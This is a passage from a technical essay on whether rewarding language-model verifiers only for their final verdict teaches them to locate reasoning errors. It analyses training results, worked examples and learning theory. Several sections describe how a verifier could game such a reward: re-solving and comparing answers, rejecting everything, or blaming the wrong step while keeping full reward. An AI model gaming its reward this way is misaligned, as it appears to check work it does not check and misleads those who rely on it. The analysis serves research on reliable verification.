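To check whether the reasoning improved accuracy, Yu and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-3B to answer immediately. On tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, these copies were on average about 5 percentage points more accurate than the ones that reasoned. On tasks where either measure ended high, reasoning improved accuracy by 18 points. This supports a conditional version of the premise, that outcome rewards strengthen reasoning when a model needs it to get the answer.

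Other results in the study support this. CIR and SR both rose reliably on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points, but SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller improvements. On the hardest level of the MATH dataset, where a small model can rarely guess the answer, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Larger models may also do better, since SR generally improved in a 7-billion-parameter version.

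The starting point mattered too. Tasks with high CIR or SR before training tended to have high values afterwards, with rank correlations of 0.40 and 0.62. On eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero, the researchers first trained the model to imitate reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini and then trained it on outcomes. With 64 examples, CIR ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Adding CIR or SR to the reward also raised both measures and kept accuracy about the same. If these results carry over to verifiers, verdict-only rewards may have very different effects depending on whether the verifier first learned to imitate good written checks. Researchers who report success should therefore describe any training that came before the reinforcement learning.

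Yu and colleagues favored tasks with many possible answers over yes-or-no tasks, so their study gives little direct evidence about verdicts. A verdict has only two possible values, which probably makes it easier for a verifier to settle on one before writing its check. If it does, the step it names would be an explanation made up afterwards. Researchers could test for this by measuring CIR on verifiers, cutting the written check short and seeing whether the verdict changes.

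### Different steps, same reward

The best theoretical case for the analogy applies the algebra of Wen and colleagues' theorem, which is about generators, to verifiers. A report is accurate if it names the true first error, or says there is no error when there is none. If the outcome labels are right and the verdict follows from the report, an accurate report always earns the reward, so α = 1. The chance that an inaccurate report earns it, β, is usually lower, so training should favour accurate reports.

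However, β can also rise to 1. Suppose that before training, the verifier blames step 3 of Tim's flawed solution in 20% of its responses, blames step 5 in 30%, and accepts the solution in the other 50%.

In the ideal case, the best trade-off between reward and GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor that depends only on its reward. Both kinds of rejection earn 1, so they keep their ratio of 2 to 3. As acceptance disappears, their shares approach 40% and 60%:

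| Response to Tim's solution | Reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blames step 3 (right) | 1 | 20% | 40% |
| Blames step 5 (wrong) | 1 | 30% | 60% |
| Accepts the solution | 0 | 50% | 0% |

Localisation accuracy has doubled, but only because the verifier now rejects the solution every time. When it rejects, it still identifies the right step only 40% of the time. Further training on Tim's solution can't improve this, because every response now gets a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero. Shao and colleagues recognised the same weakness in the reward they used for DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier.

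This calculation considers a single trace, but training changes parameters that the verifier uses on every trace. On other traces, careful checking may get more reward than inventing errors, and the verifier may then check this trace carefully too. Any improvement in step judgements like the one reported in *RL Tango* must come from such indirect effects, because the named step affects the reward only through the verdict.

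### Shortcuts to a right verdict

Adding sound traces makes some bad habits unprofitable. Suppose the training data also contain a corrected version of Tim's solution, which ends in 34. Here is what different habits would earn on the pair:

| Habit | Flawed solution | Corrected solution | Average reward | Names step 3 in the flawed one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every step | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
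| Always blames step 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| Solves the problem, compares answers, and blames step 5 if they differ | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

Comparing answers gets the same reward as checking every step, so adding more traces of this kind won't favour one method over the other. Solving the problem again may still help a verifier locate errors, because it can compare its own solution with the trace line by line. In Tim's case, it would find 16 in its solution where the trace has 8. But this only works if both solutions use similar steps. A verifier that computes the saving another way might have nothing to compare except 34 and 42.

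Another shortcut is to favour the more common verdict. If three quarters of the training traces are flawed, as in ProcessBench's Omni-MATH subset, a verifier that rejects everything gets an average reward of about 0.76. Once all its responses to a trace agree, every advantage is again zero, so this behaviour can be hard to undo. Using equal numbers of flawed and sound traces lowers the reward for rejecting everything to 0.5. Even then, subtler cues, such as a hard-looking problem or an unusually long solution, may still predict that a trace is wrong.

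A verifier can also flag a consequence of the error instead of the error itself. For example, it might calculate that streaming costs 26 dollars and reject the 18 in step 4, although 10 + 8 is 18 and the mistake came a step earlier. This explanation is closer to the truth than an invented subtraction error, but it is still wrong, and a person who corrected only step 4 would leave the original mistake in place. The auditing prompt in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) guards against this by instructing the model to find the earliest flawed step, since later ones may depend on it. A verdict-only reward gives no extra credit for following that instruction.

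These shortcuts follow from the definition of the reward. How often trained verifiers use them is a question for experiments.

### Right answers from wrong steps

The discussion so far has assumed that the outcome labels are correct. But labels based on final answers are often wrong about the reasoning, and a verifier that checks the reasoning accurately can then score lower in training than one that relies on a shortcut.

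*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes how a generator trained on outcomes reached right answers by faulty reasoning. Sometimes it checked a pattern for n = 1, 2 and 3 and concluded that the pattern held for every n. Sometimes it applied an operation without checking that it was allowed, or used an unsound method that happened to give the right number. Some solutions contained the "miracle steps" of the title, where the correct result appeared after a confused derivation. Some also contained errors that did not affect the answer.

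On competition problems, such cases can be very common. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports results for 146 problems with final answers, of which models answered 117 correctly. Human checkers found sound reasoning behind only 58 of the 117, or 49.6%. Imagine using these 146 solutions to train verifiers, with labels from an answer checker. If all 29 solutions with wrong answers are flawed, different verifiers would earn:

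| Verifier | Verdicts that match the label | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Finds every error and rejects every flawed solution | 29 + 58 = 87 | 0.60 |
| Accepts everything | 117 | 0.80 |
| Solves every problem correctly and compares answers | 146 | 1.00 |

A perfect checker would receive less reward than a verifier that accepts everything. In Wen and colleagues' notation, α has fallen to 0.60, and β may well be higher. If so, training would discourage accurate reports. The effect is much smaller on easy problems, where right answers seldom come with wrong steps.

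### Problems too hard to solve again

The best reply to these objections is that re-solving is a shortcut only on problems the verifier can solve. On a problem beyond its ability, finding the error may be the easiest way to reach the right verdict. Many people who could not write an olympiad proof can still spot a division by zero in one.

A simple calculation shows when checking pays better. Suppose half the training traces are sound, the labels are accurate, and the verifier solves a problem correctly with probability s. If it compares answers, it passes a sound trace only when its own answer is right, which happens with probability s. It rejects nearly all flawed traces, because its own answer will rarely match the same wrong one. Its average reward is therefore about (1 + s)/2. A verifier that checks steps and passes a share c of sound traces while rejecting a share d of flawed ones earns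 (c + d)/2. Checking steps is the better strategy when

c + d > 1 + s.

If the verifier solves 95% of the problems, step checking has to be nearly perfect to score as well as comparing answers. If it solves 10%, comparing answers scores about 0.55, while a modest step checker with c = 0.9 and d = 0.5 scores 0.70. Verdict-only training should therefore teach more about localisation when the training problems are too hard for the verifier to solve. But final-answer labels are also least reliable on hard problems, as ProcessBench's counts of right answers with wrong steps show.

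For some problems, checking a solution is provably easier than finding one, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a logical formula satisfied by exactly one combination of true and false values. No efficient algorithm can find that combination for every such formula, but checking a proposed combination only requires substituting the values.

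Their example supports the claim that verdicts can be easier than solutions, but it doesn't show that locating the first error is easy. Take the formula

(x or y) and (x or not y) and (not x or y),

which is true only when x and y are both true. Suppose a trace sets x to false in step 1 and y to true in step 2. Substitution shows that the second bracket is false, so the verdict is "incorrect". But the false bracket contains both x and y, and changing either value would repair it. To know that step 1 was the mistake, the verifier needs the full solution.

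This is true of large formulas as well. Balcan and colleagues show that when a problem has a single correct trace and few options at each step, a verifier that always detects the first departure from that trace can be used to solve the problem. The solver tries each option for the first step, keeps the one the verifier accepts, and does the same for each later step. If the first wrong step in these formulas could be located efficiently, the solution could be found efficiently too, which the complexity assumption rules out. Ordinary mathematical errors are often easier to locate, since a false calculation is wrong wherever it appears. Still, the example proves that a verifier can easily reach the right verdict on a problem where locating the error is hard.

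### Formal results on learning verifiers

The same 2025 paper sets out a general theory of how a verifier can learn to check reasoning. A verifier reads a problem and the first few steps of a trace, then classifies the latest step as valid ("yes") or invalid ("no"). It does this after every step, and its first "no" marks the error. The theory assumes that H, the class of candidate verifiers, contains one that is always right.

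In the simplest version, the learner receives random traces labelled as correct or faulty, and for each faulty trace it also learns which step was the first wrong one. It then picks any verifier in H that agrees with all these labels. A verifier with an error rate above ε will agree with m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, so enough examples will probably eliminate all the bad ones. To get an error rate of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, the learner needs

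m = (1/ε)(log |H| + log (1/δ))

examples, where |H| is the number of verifiers in the class. With a million candidates, an error rate of 5% and 99% confidence, that comes to about 370 traces. The error rate covers localisation as well as verdicts, because a verifier that rejects a trace at the wrong step counts as mistaken.

This guarantee depends on labels that give the position of each first error, and verdict labels alone would not support it. Suppose H also contains a verifier that accepts every step before the last and rejects the last step exactly when the trace contains an error. Its verdicts are always right, so no number of verdict labels could distinguish it from a perfect verifier, even though it places every error at the last step. A single position label on a trace with an earlier error would rule it out.

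Verdict labels could be enough if H contained no such verifiers, for example if every verifier had to judge a step by the same local rules wherever the step appeared. A neural network has no such restriction built in. The analogy with generators leaves open whether pretraining gives the network a strong enough preference for local checking.

The 2025 paper also considers a learner that sees only correct traces, supplied by a trusted source. If each problem has few correct traces and the learner receives all of them, it can treat every departure from them as an error. These traces have no position labels but provide the same information. The paper distinguishes a verifier that rejects every faulty trace somewhere from one that rejects it at the first wrong step. Error localisation requires the second kind, but a verdict-only reward requires only the first.

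A follow-up by Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, deals with traces that don't come from a fixed distribution, as happens when a generator changes its output in response to the verifier. In each round, the learner predicts the first faulty step or says that there is none, and an expert then reveals the truth. The researchers separate two mistakes. A soundness mistake places the error too late or misses it altogether. A completeness mistake places it too early, or reports an error in a sound trace. A verdict-only reward treats them very differently on Tim's solution:

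| Verifier's output | Type of mistake | Verdict reward |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 or 2 | Completeness | 1 |
| Step 3 | None | 1 |
| Step 4 or 5 | Soundness | 1 |
| No error | Soundness | 0 |

Avoiding all soundness mistakes can greatly increase the total number of mistakes. A learner that follows the majority of the verifiers still consistent with the evidence makes at most log₂ |H| mistakes, or about 20 for a million candidates. A learner that may never accept a faulty step has to reject whenever any remaining candidate does, and in the worst case it makes |H| − 1 mistakes, nearly a million. Allowing even one soundness mistake can eliminate almost all of these. If each candidate rejects exactly one trace, the learner can accept everything until the expert identifies a faulty trace, which reveals the correct candidate.

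The distinction between completeness and soundness mistakes matters when a verifier guides a generator. A generator with a 50% chance of writing each step correctly will complete ten correct steps in a row about once in a thousand attempts. If a verifier checks each step and the generator tries again after every rejection, the pair can succeed far more often. A completeness mistake usually just means another attempt, or at worst leads the system to answer "I don't know". A soundness mistake lets a wrong step into the solution, and the generator builds on it. Balcan and colleagues prove that the rate of incorrect finished solutions depends on the verifier's soundness mistakes, and that a perfectly sound verifier would bring it to zero.

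To train such a verifier, their method again needs an expert to identify its first mistake, or a complete set of correct traces in place of the expert. A verifier that judged by comparing final answers would be little use here, because it would have no answer to compare until the generator finished.

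## Step scores learned from final answers

A model trained only on final-answer labels can still judge an unfinished trace if it learns to predict whether the final answer will be correct. It does not write out checks of the reasoning, but it shows how much a model can learn about individual steps from final answers alone.

### The first outcome-trained scorers

Cobbe and colleagues compared a verifier that predicted correctness after every token with one that predicted it only at the end of the solution. The every-token verifier learned more slowly at first, but it became better at picking correct solutions and was still improving when the end-only verifier had begun to overfit. However, the end-only verifier performed about as well when trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting. Scoring every token may therefore have helped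 largely by reducing overfitting, rather than by making the verifier attend more closely to the reasoning.

Cobbe and colleagues showed the token scores for five hand-picked solutions. One solution states that someone spent 64 dollars when the total was 64 + 16 + 8 = 88. The verifier rejects it after this mistake, but the score had already been drifting down before it. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which led them to suspect that their verifiers often relied on coarse heuristics.

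Uesato and colleagues trained an outcome reward model (ORM) on final answers, took its prediction after every step, and compared the predictions with human labels for 913 steps in 162 solutions. The predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time but matched outcome labels, the kind used to train the model, only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the final answer internally.

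Their ORM also helped to avoid bad reasoning. When a majority vote chose among 96 solutions to each problem, 11.4% of the chosen solutions with right answers contained a wrong step. Selecting with the ORM lowered this to 4.4%, close to the 3.5% for a process reward model (PRM) trained on human step labels. All these solutions end in the right answer, so comparing answers can't explain the difference.

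The 85% figure may overstate how well the ORM located errors. The annotators marked the first major mistake, and every step from there on counted as incorrect. Tim's five steps would be labelled correct, correct, incorrect, incorrect, incorrect. A scorer that judged the first three steps correct and the last two incorrect would match four of the five labels, or 80%, while placing the first error at the wrong step.

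Uesato and colleagues warned that their finding might not extend beyond grade-school problems, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. Later tests on harder problems support this warning. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer on outcome labels copied to every step. Its ProcessBench F1 was 49.9 on the grade-school problems but about 28 on each of the two olympiad subsets. A comparison model trained on a fifth of PRM800K's human labels scored 69.8 on the grade-school problems and about 48 on the olympiad subsets.

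### What the score estimates

Consider all the traces that begin with the same t steps, and suppose a fraction p of them end in the right answer. If the scorer outputs f for this beginning, its average squared error is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²,

which is smallest when f = p. Cross-entropy loss has the same minimum. An ideal scorer therefore outputs the probability of eventually getting the right answer, as a theorem in *AutoPSV* (2024) also states. This probability is the step value:

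Vₜ = P(final answer is correct | problem, steps 1 to t)

The probability assumes that a particular generator writes the rest of the trace. V₀ is the generator's chance of success before it has written anything. The advantage of step t is the change it makes to the value:

Aₜ = Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁

Suppose Tim's problem goes to a generator that solves it 70% of the time and rarely rereads the question. The values might look like this:

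| Step | Correct? | Value after the step | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.70 | – |
| 1. Cable costs 60 dollars | Yes | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 2. Netflix costs 10 dollars | Yes | 0.75 | +0.05 |
| 3. The bundle costs 8 dollars | No | 0.10 | −0.65 |
| 4. Streaming costs 18 dollars | Follows from step 3 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 5. Tim saves 42 dollars | Follows from step 4 | 0.00 | −0.05 |

The score drops most at the error. *AutoPSV* uses such drops to label steps. It trains a scorer on outcomes, calculates the relative change in the scorer's output from each step to the next, and looks for the first change beyond a threshold. Step 3 lowers the score by 87%, a drop that would exceed almost any threshold.

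Looking for a drop in the score is a safer way to locate an error than looking for a low score. On an olympiad problem that the generator solves 20% of the time, the score starts at 0.20 and may stay low through several correct steps. A rule that flags the first score below 0.5 would mark step 1 as the error, even though that step is correct.

### Errors that don't lower the value, and sound steps that do

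Now suppose another generator makes the same mistake but usually rereads the question before it finishes. In step 4, it uses the correct price of 10 dollars per service to change the bundle to 20 × 80% = 16, then adds Netflix to get 26. Step 5 gives the right saving of 34 dollars. Step 3 is still wrong, but its value is high because this generator will probably fix it.

The opposite can happen too. Take the sum 1/(1×2) + 1/(2×3) + … + 1/(9×10). The quick way is to write each term as a difference, such as 1/2 − 1/3, so that almost everything cancels. A generator instead writes:

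1. The sum is 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … + 1/90.
2. Put everything over the common denominator 2520.
3. The numerators are 1260, 420, 210, 126, 84, 60, 45, 35 and 28.
4. They add up to 2268.
5. 2268/2520 = 9/10.

Every step is correct. But step 2 commits the generator to long arithmetic, in which it often slips, so its chance of success might halve:

| Trace | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
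|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tim's problem, error corrected in step 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Sum of fractions, no errors | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The wrong step in Tim's problem has an advantage of −0.05, while the sound step in the fraction problem has an advantage of −0.40, so any threshold that catches the error also flags the sound step. A perfect estimate of the value would not help, because the value measures how likely a generator is to reach the correct final answer, not whether what it wrote is true. The value of "the bundle costs 8 dollars" is 0.10 for the careless generator and 0.75 for the careful one, but the statement is false in both traces.

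### Labels from rollouts

*Math-Shepherd* estimates the same value, Vₜ, by sampling K rollouts from step t and taking the fraction that reach the known answer. Many later verifiers, such as StepWiser, build on this method.

*Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) trains a scorer to predict these fractions directly. The cruder yes-or-no version labels a step good if at least one of K attempts succeeds, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − Vₜ)ᴷ.

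If the generator reaches the correct answer from a step 10% of the time, eight rollouts give that step a 57% chance of being labelled good, even if it is wrong, and a 43% chance of being labelled bad, even if it is sound and the problem is just hard. Scoring the step by the fraction of rollouts that succeed avoids this cut-off but is still noisy. If two consecutive steps both have a true value of 0.5, the difference between their estimates has a standard deviation of 0.25, so a drop of that size can easily be chance.

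More rollouts would reduce the sampling noise, but they take a lot of compute. *SAPO* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 10,000 problems with ten traces of eight steps each. One rollout per step would require 800,000 rollouts, and eight per step would require 6.4 million. More rollouts also wouldn't fix the deeper mismatch, because even with unlimited sampling, the yes-or-no label would mark any step as good if the generator had even a slight chance of recovering from it.

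To save rollouts, Chen and colleagues combine them with score drops. Their scorer, which starts from a small set of rollout labels, guesses that the first error is at the step with the largest drop. The generator then attempts rollouts from just before and just after that step:

- If only the rollouts from before the step succeed, the guess stands.
- If rollouts from both points succeed, the guess was too early.
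- If rollouts from both points fail, the guess was too late.

This used between a third and a half of the computation needed to label every step. Chen and colleagues also tested scorers on 3,786 solutions to grade-school problems in which GPT-4o had marked the first wrong step. Over repeated rounds of training, the scorer that learned only from final answers peaked in accuracy and then tended to get worse, while the scorer with corrected step labels generally kept improving. The models had at most 2 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

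### Implicit rewards

Another approach gets step scores from the probabilities that a language model assigns to text. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*. They start with two copies of a model, keep one fixed as the reference, and train the other. The score of a whole trace y for problem x is

r(y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where π is the probability under the trained model, π_ref is the probability under the reference model, and β is a scaling constant. Training adjusts π so that r(y) is high for traces with right answers and low for the rest. No step labels are necessary.

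Because a language model's probability for a trace is a product over its tokens, the logarithm splits into a sum. Each step therefore has its own score:

rₜ = β log [π(step t | x, earlier steps) / π_ref(step t | x, earlier steps)]

With β = 1, the five steps of Tim's solution might score +0.1, 0.0, −3.0, −0.1 and 0.0. The −3.0 means the trained model assigns step 3 about one-twentieth of the probability that the reference model does. The total is also −3.0, which corresponds, under a standard conversion, to a 5% probability that the answer is right. But a score of −0.6 on every step would give the same total and fit the label equally well.

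What settles the split is how the total varies across other traces that begin the same way. Since each model's probabilities add up to 1, the scores of the first t steps must satisfy

r₁ + … + rₜ = β log E[exp(r(y)/β)],

where E is the average over the ways the reference model might continue from step t. The running total is thus a kind of step value, but one that gives extra weight to the best continuations. Suppose β = 1, successful traces score +3 and failed traces score −3. If half the continuations from a step succeed, the running total there is about 2.3, not 0. A mistake that the generator fixes half the time would barely show.

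*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes PRIME, a method that uses these scores to train generators. As the generator improves, PRIME keeps updating the scorer on the final-answer labels of new traces. The generator receives a reward for each token as well as for its final answer. Better problem-solving with this method would show that the token rewards help training, but they can help without identifying the first wrong step.

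### What the theory of outcome supervision proves

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* gives a theoretical reason why such rewards can be useful. Its main theorem supposes that each step has a hidden reward and that the learner sees only the total for each trace. The learner picks the reward function whose totals best fit the data, using least squares. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in predicting the average total reward of a generator π is then at most a constant times

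H^(3/2) √(C log(|R|/δ) / N),

where H is the number of steps, |R| the number of candidate reward functions and N the number of traces. C measures how well the data cover what π does. It is the largest factor by which π takes any particular step, in any particular situation, more often than the generator that produced the data.

Simpler analyses use the corresponding factor for whole traces, which can be exponentially larger. The gap between the two factors depends on different traces passing through the same situation, as different chess games can reach the same position. For a language model, the situation is usually the entire text so far, in which case the last step identifies the whole trace and the two factors are equal.

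The theorem concerns totals, and very different step rewards can have the same total. For example, a reward function could assign each step's reward to the next step, with the last step also keeping its own. Its total would be right for every trace, so it would predict every generator's average reward perfectly, but it would place Tim's error at step 4.

A further result in the same work is about advantages. It proves that the advantage function of any generator can serve as an optimal process reward, whereas using values as rewards can lead to worse results. The reason is easy to see from the definition of Aₜ. When the advantages along a trace are added, the intermediate values cancel:

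A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ = (1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0) − V₀

V₀ is the same for every trace on a given problem, so a generator that maximises the summed advantages also maximises its chance of a right answer. Summed values don't cancel this way and can favour a trace just because it spends many steps at a high value.

"Optimal" here means that the reward leads to the best generator. The advantage of −0.40 for the common denominator step is a good training signal because it steers the generator towards the quicker method. But the step is valid despite its negative score, so the theorem doesn't show that outcome training locates invalid steps.

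### Scores on ProcessBench

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FreePRM*, report ProcessBench results for several of these methods. The accuracies below are averages over the four subsets, calculated from their figures:

| Model | Source of step scores | Flawed traces with the first error located | Sound traces passed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | Rollouts | 20% | 79% | 31.5 |
| EurusPRM, first stage | Implicit rewards | 32% | 31% | 31.2 |
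| FreePRM | Outcome labels copied to every step | 41% | 79% | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | Human step labels | 42% | 90% | 56.5 |

Math-Shepherd and EurusPRM, which comes from the researchers who developed implicit rewards, have almost the same F1 but make different mistakes. Math-Shepherd accepts most sound traces but misses most errors, as one would expect if its rollout labels mark wrong steps as correct when a generator can recover from them. EurusPRM finds more errors but also reports errors in more than two thirds of sound traces. Its second stage scores 31.3 and has the same weakness.

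FreePRM locates nearly as many errors overall as the model trained on human labels, and more on grade-school problems (64% against 53%). It does worse on the olympiad subsets and raises more false alarms.

The method starts by labelling every step of a trace with the trace's outcome. To limit the damage from wrong labels, the model divides its probability for each step among three options: right, wrong and a neutral "buffer". In a trace with a wrong answer, training raises

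p_wrong + b × p_buffer,

where b is 1 with probability p_buffer and 0 otherwise. In a trace with a right answer, p_right takes the place of p_wrong. The buffer lets the model avoid committing itself on a step whose label doesn't fit, and the random b stops it from putting all its probability there. The last step has no buffer and counts three times as much, because it is the step most closely tied to the outcome.

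These details account for much of the result. Trained on a fifth of the data, a version without the random b or the extra weight on the last step had an F1 of 28.5. Adding the random b raised it to 34.3, and also giving the last step triple weight raised it to 49.1. A weight of 5 instead of 3 lowered it to 35.9.

This sensitivity is a reason for caution. F1 also fell from 49.1 to 41.7 when the researchers doubled the amount of data, then rose to 53.0 with all of it. They used ProcessBench itself to measure the effects of the last-step weight and the score threshold. If they also used it to choose the final settings, 53.0 is probably somewhat higher than the method would achieve on a new test.

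Still, FreePRM can locate an error precisely, even though no training label marked individual arithmetic errors. In one example that Sun and colleagues selected, a solution counts the ways to seat 14 delegates in national groups. The first two steps are correct and receive scores of 0.97 and 0.99. The third multiplies 6 by 518,400 and gets 3,104,400 instead of 3,110,400, and the score drops to 0.11.

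### Modelling breaks and repairs

Gan and colleagues' own method, Reasoning State Propagation (RSP), does not copy outcomes to every step. Their model treats the reasoning after each step as either valid or invalid and estimates two probabilities. The break probability αₜ is the chance that step t makes valid reasoning invalid, and the repair probability ρₜ is the chance that it makes invalid reasoning valid again. If gₜ is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step t, then

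gₜ = gₜ₋₁(1 − αₜ) + (1 − gₜ₋₁)ρₜ, with g₀ = 1.

The predicted error is the first step with gₜ below 0.5. In Tim's trace, a break probability of 0.9 at step 3 would lower gₜ from nearly 1 to about 0.1. If a later step corrected the mistake, a high repair probability would raise gₜ again, but step 3 would still be the predicted error.

Outcome labels apply only to the final value of gₜ, and training passes their influence back through the earlier steps. Gan and colleagues tested versions with different labels, along with the scorer described earlier that copies outcomes to every step:

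| Method | Labels | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy when choosing among solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome copied to every step | Outcomes | 37.6 | 73.9% |
| RSP | Outcomes | 56.2 | 74.2% |
| RSP | Human step labels | 58.3 | 72.0% |
| RSP | Both | 65.8 | 74.4% |

The first two rows show the most encouraging result for learning from outcomes. A better model of how errors enter a trace and leave it came with a gain of almost 19 points, without any step labels. This model also nearly matched the version trained on human step labels, although that version used only a fifth of PRM800K.

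However, the outcome labels in this experiment contained more information than a final-answer check. The data came from the AceMath-RM collection, whose creators used a 72-billion-parameter reward model to rank solutions and keep the clearer cases. According to Gan and colleagues, this filtering also removed some solutions that reached the right answer despite errors in their reasoning. The outcome-only score might be lower without this filtering.

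Adding human labels to the outcome-only version raised F1 by 9.6 points but improved the choice among solutions by only 0.2. In a separate test, the researchers kept the human labels fixed and increased the ratio of outcome-labelled to step-labelled traces from 1:1 to 9:1. The scorer became better at guiding a generator's search, but its ProcessBench score hardly changed.

One reason may be that a trace is labelled "incorrect" whether it goes wrong at step 3 or step 5, so the label doesn't show where the error is. The outcome's influence also shrinks as it passes back through the steps. Each step multiplies it by 1 − αₜ − ρₜ, which had a median of 0.092 in the trained model. Three typical steps would reduce it to less than a thousandth, although some steps preserve much more of it.

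### Scores inside failed samples

A scorer can appear to find errors when it mostly recognises bad outputs. Han, Hu and Liu (2026) give a clear example in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*. Their generator refines all positions of its output together over many rounds, instead of writing from left to right. They trained a critic to score every position, using one pass-or-fail label for the whole output. On Sudoku puzzles, a program can check which individual cells are wrong.

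The researchers used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the scores separate right cells from wrong ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right cell scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The scores separated right cells from wrong ones well when the researchers ranked the cells of 96 samples together, but within failed samples alone, the AUC was only 0.56 to 0.63.

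A small example explains the gap. Suppose a critic gives 0.9 to every cell of a solved puzzle and 0.1 to every cell of a failed one. Take nine solved puzzles and one failed puzzle, each with four cells to fill in, and let two cells of the failed puzzle be wrong. There are 76 ways to pair a wrong cell with a right one:

- In 72 pairs, the right cell is from a solved puzzle and has the higher score.
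- In 4 pairs, both cells are from the failed puzzle and their scores are tied, which counts as half a success.

The pooled AUC is (72 + 2)/76, or 0.97. Within the failed puzzle it is 0.5, because the critic's scores don't distinguish wrong cells from correct ones. The pooled figure is high because the critic can tell solved puzzles from failed ones, which doesn't require locating the errors.

The scores from Han and colleagues' critic did give some information about where the errors were. In failed Sudoku samples, the cell with the lowest score was wrong 62–65% of the time, against 42% for a randomly chosen cell. When the researchers changed one cell of a correct solution, that cell's score fell the most in 11–22% of cases, against 1.2% by chance.

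The gap between verdicts and localisation was even larger on Countdown, where the task is to combine given numbers to reach a target. Late in the process, the critic could pick a successful sample from a group of eight almost every time, but its position scores had an AUC of 0.47 against step labels, no better than guessing.

The training objective helps to explain this. The critic reads the whole output before scoring any position, and every position has the same target, so its loss is lowest when all positions receive the same score, the probability that the whole output passes. Any ability to locate errors is therefore a by-product that perfect training would remove. A scorer that reads from left to right is better suited to locating errors because it must score each step before seeing the rest, so its ideal scores can differ from step to step.

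Pooling steps across traces can also inflate the results of left-to-right scorers. Uesato and colleagues' 85% is an average over every step of every trace, so it reflects both how well the scorer recognises bad traces and how well it finds where they went wrong. ProcessBench avoids this problem by requiring the exact position of the error in each flawed trace.

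## Generative verifiers rewarded only for their verdict

The scorers in the previous section output only numbers. *RL Tango* uses outcome labels to train a verifier that writes out its checks. The verifier analyses every step in words, marks each one correct or incorrect, and then gives a verdict. Only the verdict and the format earn reward, so this is a direct test of whether step judgements improve without step labels.

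### Training a generator and a verifier in turns

The generator was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had already learned from 113,000 maths prompts to write solutions in marked steps. The verifier started from Qwen2.5-7B, a general base model that is weaker at mathematics, and it had no written checks to imitate. Training then repeated this cycle:

1. The generator writes five solutions to each problem, and the verifier judges every step of each solution.
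2. The generator learns from two signals, its final answer and the verifier's step judgements. In a solution with K steps, each step earns +1/K if the verifier accepts it and −1/K if not.
3. After three such updates of the generator, the verifier gets one update. It reads a new solution five times and earns a reward for each of its five reports.

If the verifier flags only step 3 of Tim's solution, the generator gets −0.2 for that step and +0.2 for each of the other four. An inaccurate verifier would therefore mislead the generator. To limit this, the developers trained the verifier for 40 training steps before it guided the generator. They also gave its judgements a small weight, which fell from 0.1 to 0.001 over the run.

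The verifier earns nothing when the generator improves. Its own reward is

r = c + 0.8f,

where c is 1 if its verdict agrees with the answer checker and 0 if it doesn't, and f is a format score. The format score starts at 1 and falls for each broken rule, such as a missing analysis of a step or a mistake in the step numbers.

The format score rewards the verifier for judging every step, whether or not the judgements are correct. On Tim's solution, the verifier gets 1.8 for five judgements and the right verdict, whichever steps it flags. *RL Tango* also mentions no rule requiring the verdict to follow from the step judgements. In one of the paper's examples, the verifier points out all three wrong steps in a solution and then accepts the solution.

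In another printed example, the verifier gives the right verdict but flags the wrong step. The problem asks for how many whole numbers n the expression √(log n (2 − log n)/(log n − 3)) is a real number. The solution says 1,000, but the answer is 901. The first mistake is in step 12, which calls a fraction positive although its numerator is positive and its denominator is negative. The verifier confuses an interval for log n with an interval for n, so it flags step 11, which only lists the intervals to examine. Its verdict of "incorrect" would still earn the full reward.

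### Always answering "incorrect"

Early in training, the generator gets most problems wrong, so "incorrect" is usually the right verdict. The developers found that with the ordinary GRPO advantage, the verifier quickly began to reject everything. This is class collapse, in which a classifier settles on the most common label. In a batch with 225 wrong solutions and 25 right ones, a verifier that always says "incorrect" is right 90% of the time.

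Their remedy multiplies each response's advantage by a weight inversely proportional to the square root of the number of solutions with the same outcome label. In this batch, responses to right solutions would count √(225/25) = 3 times as much as responses to wrong ones. This would reduce the wrong solutions' total influence from nine times that of the right ones to three times. The weighting also has to take effect early, because if all five responses to a right solution say "incorrect" in the proper format, their advantages are zero and a larger weight changes nothing.

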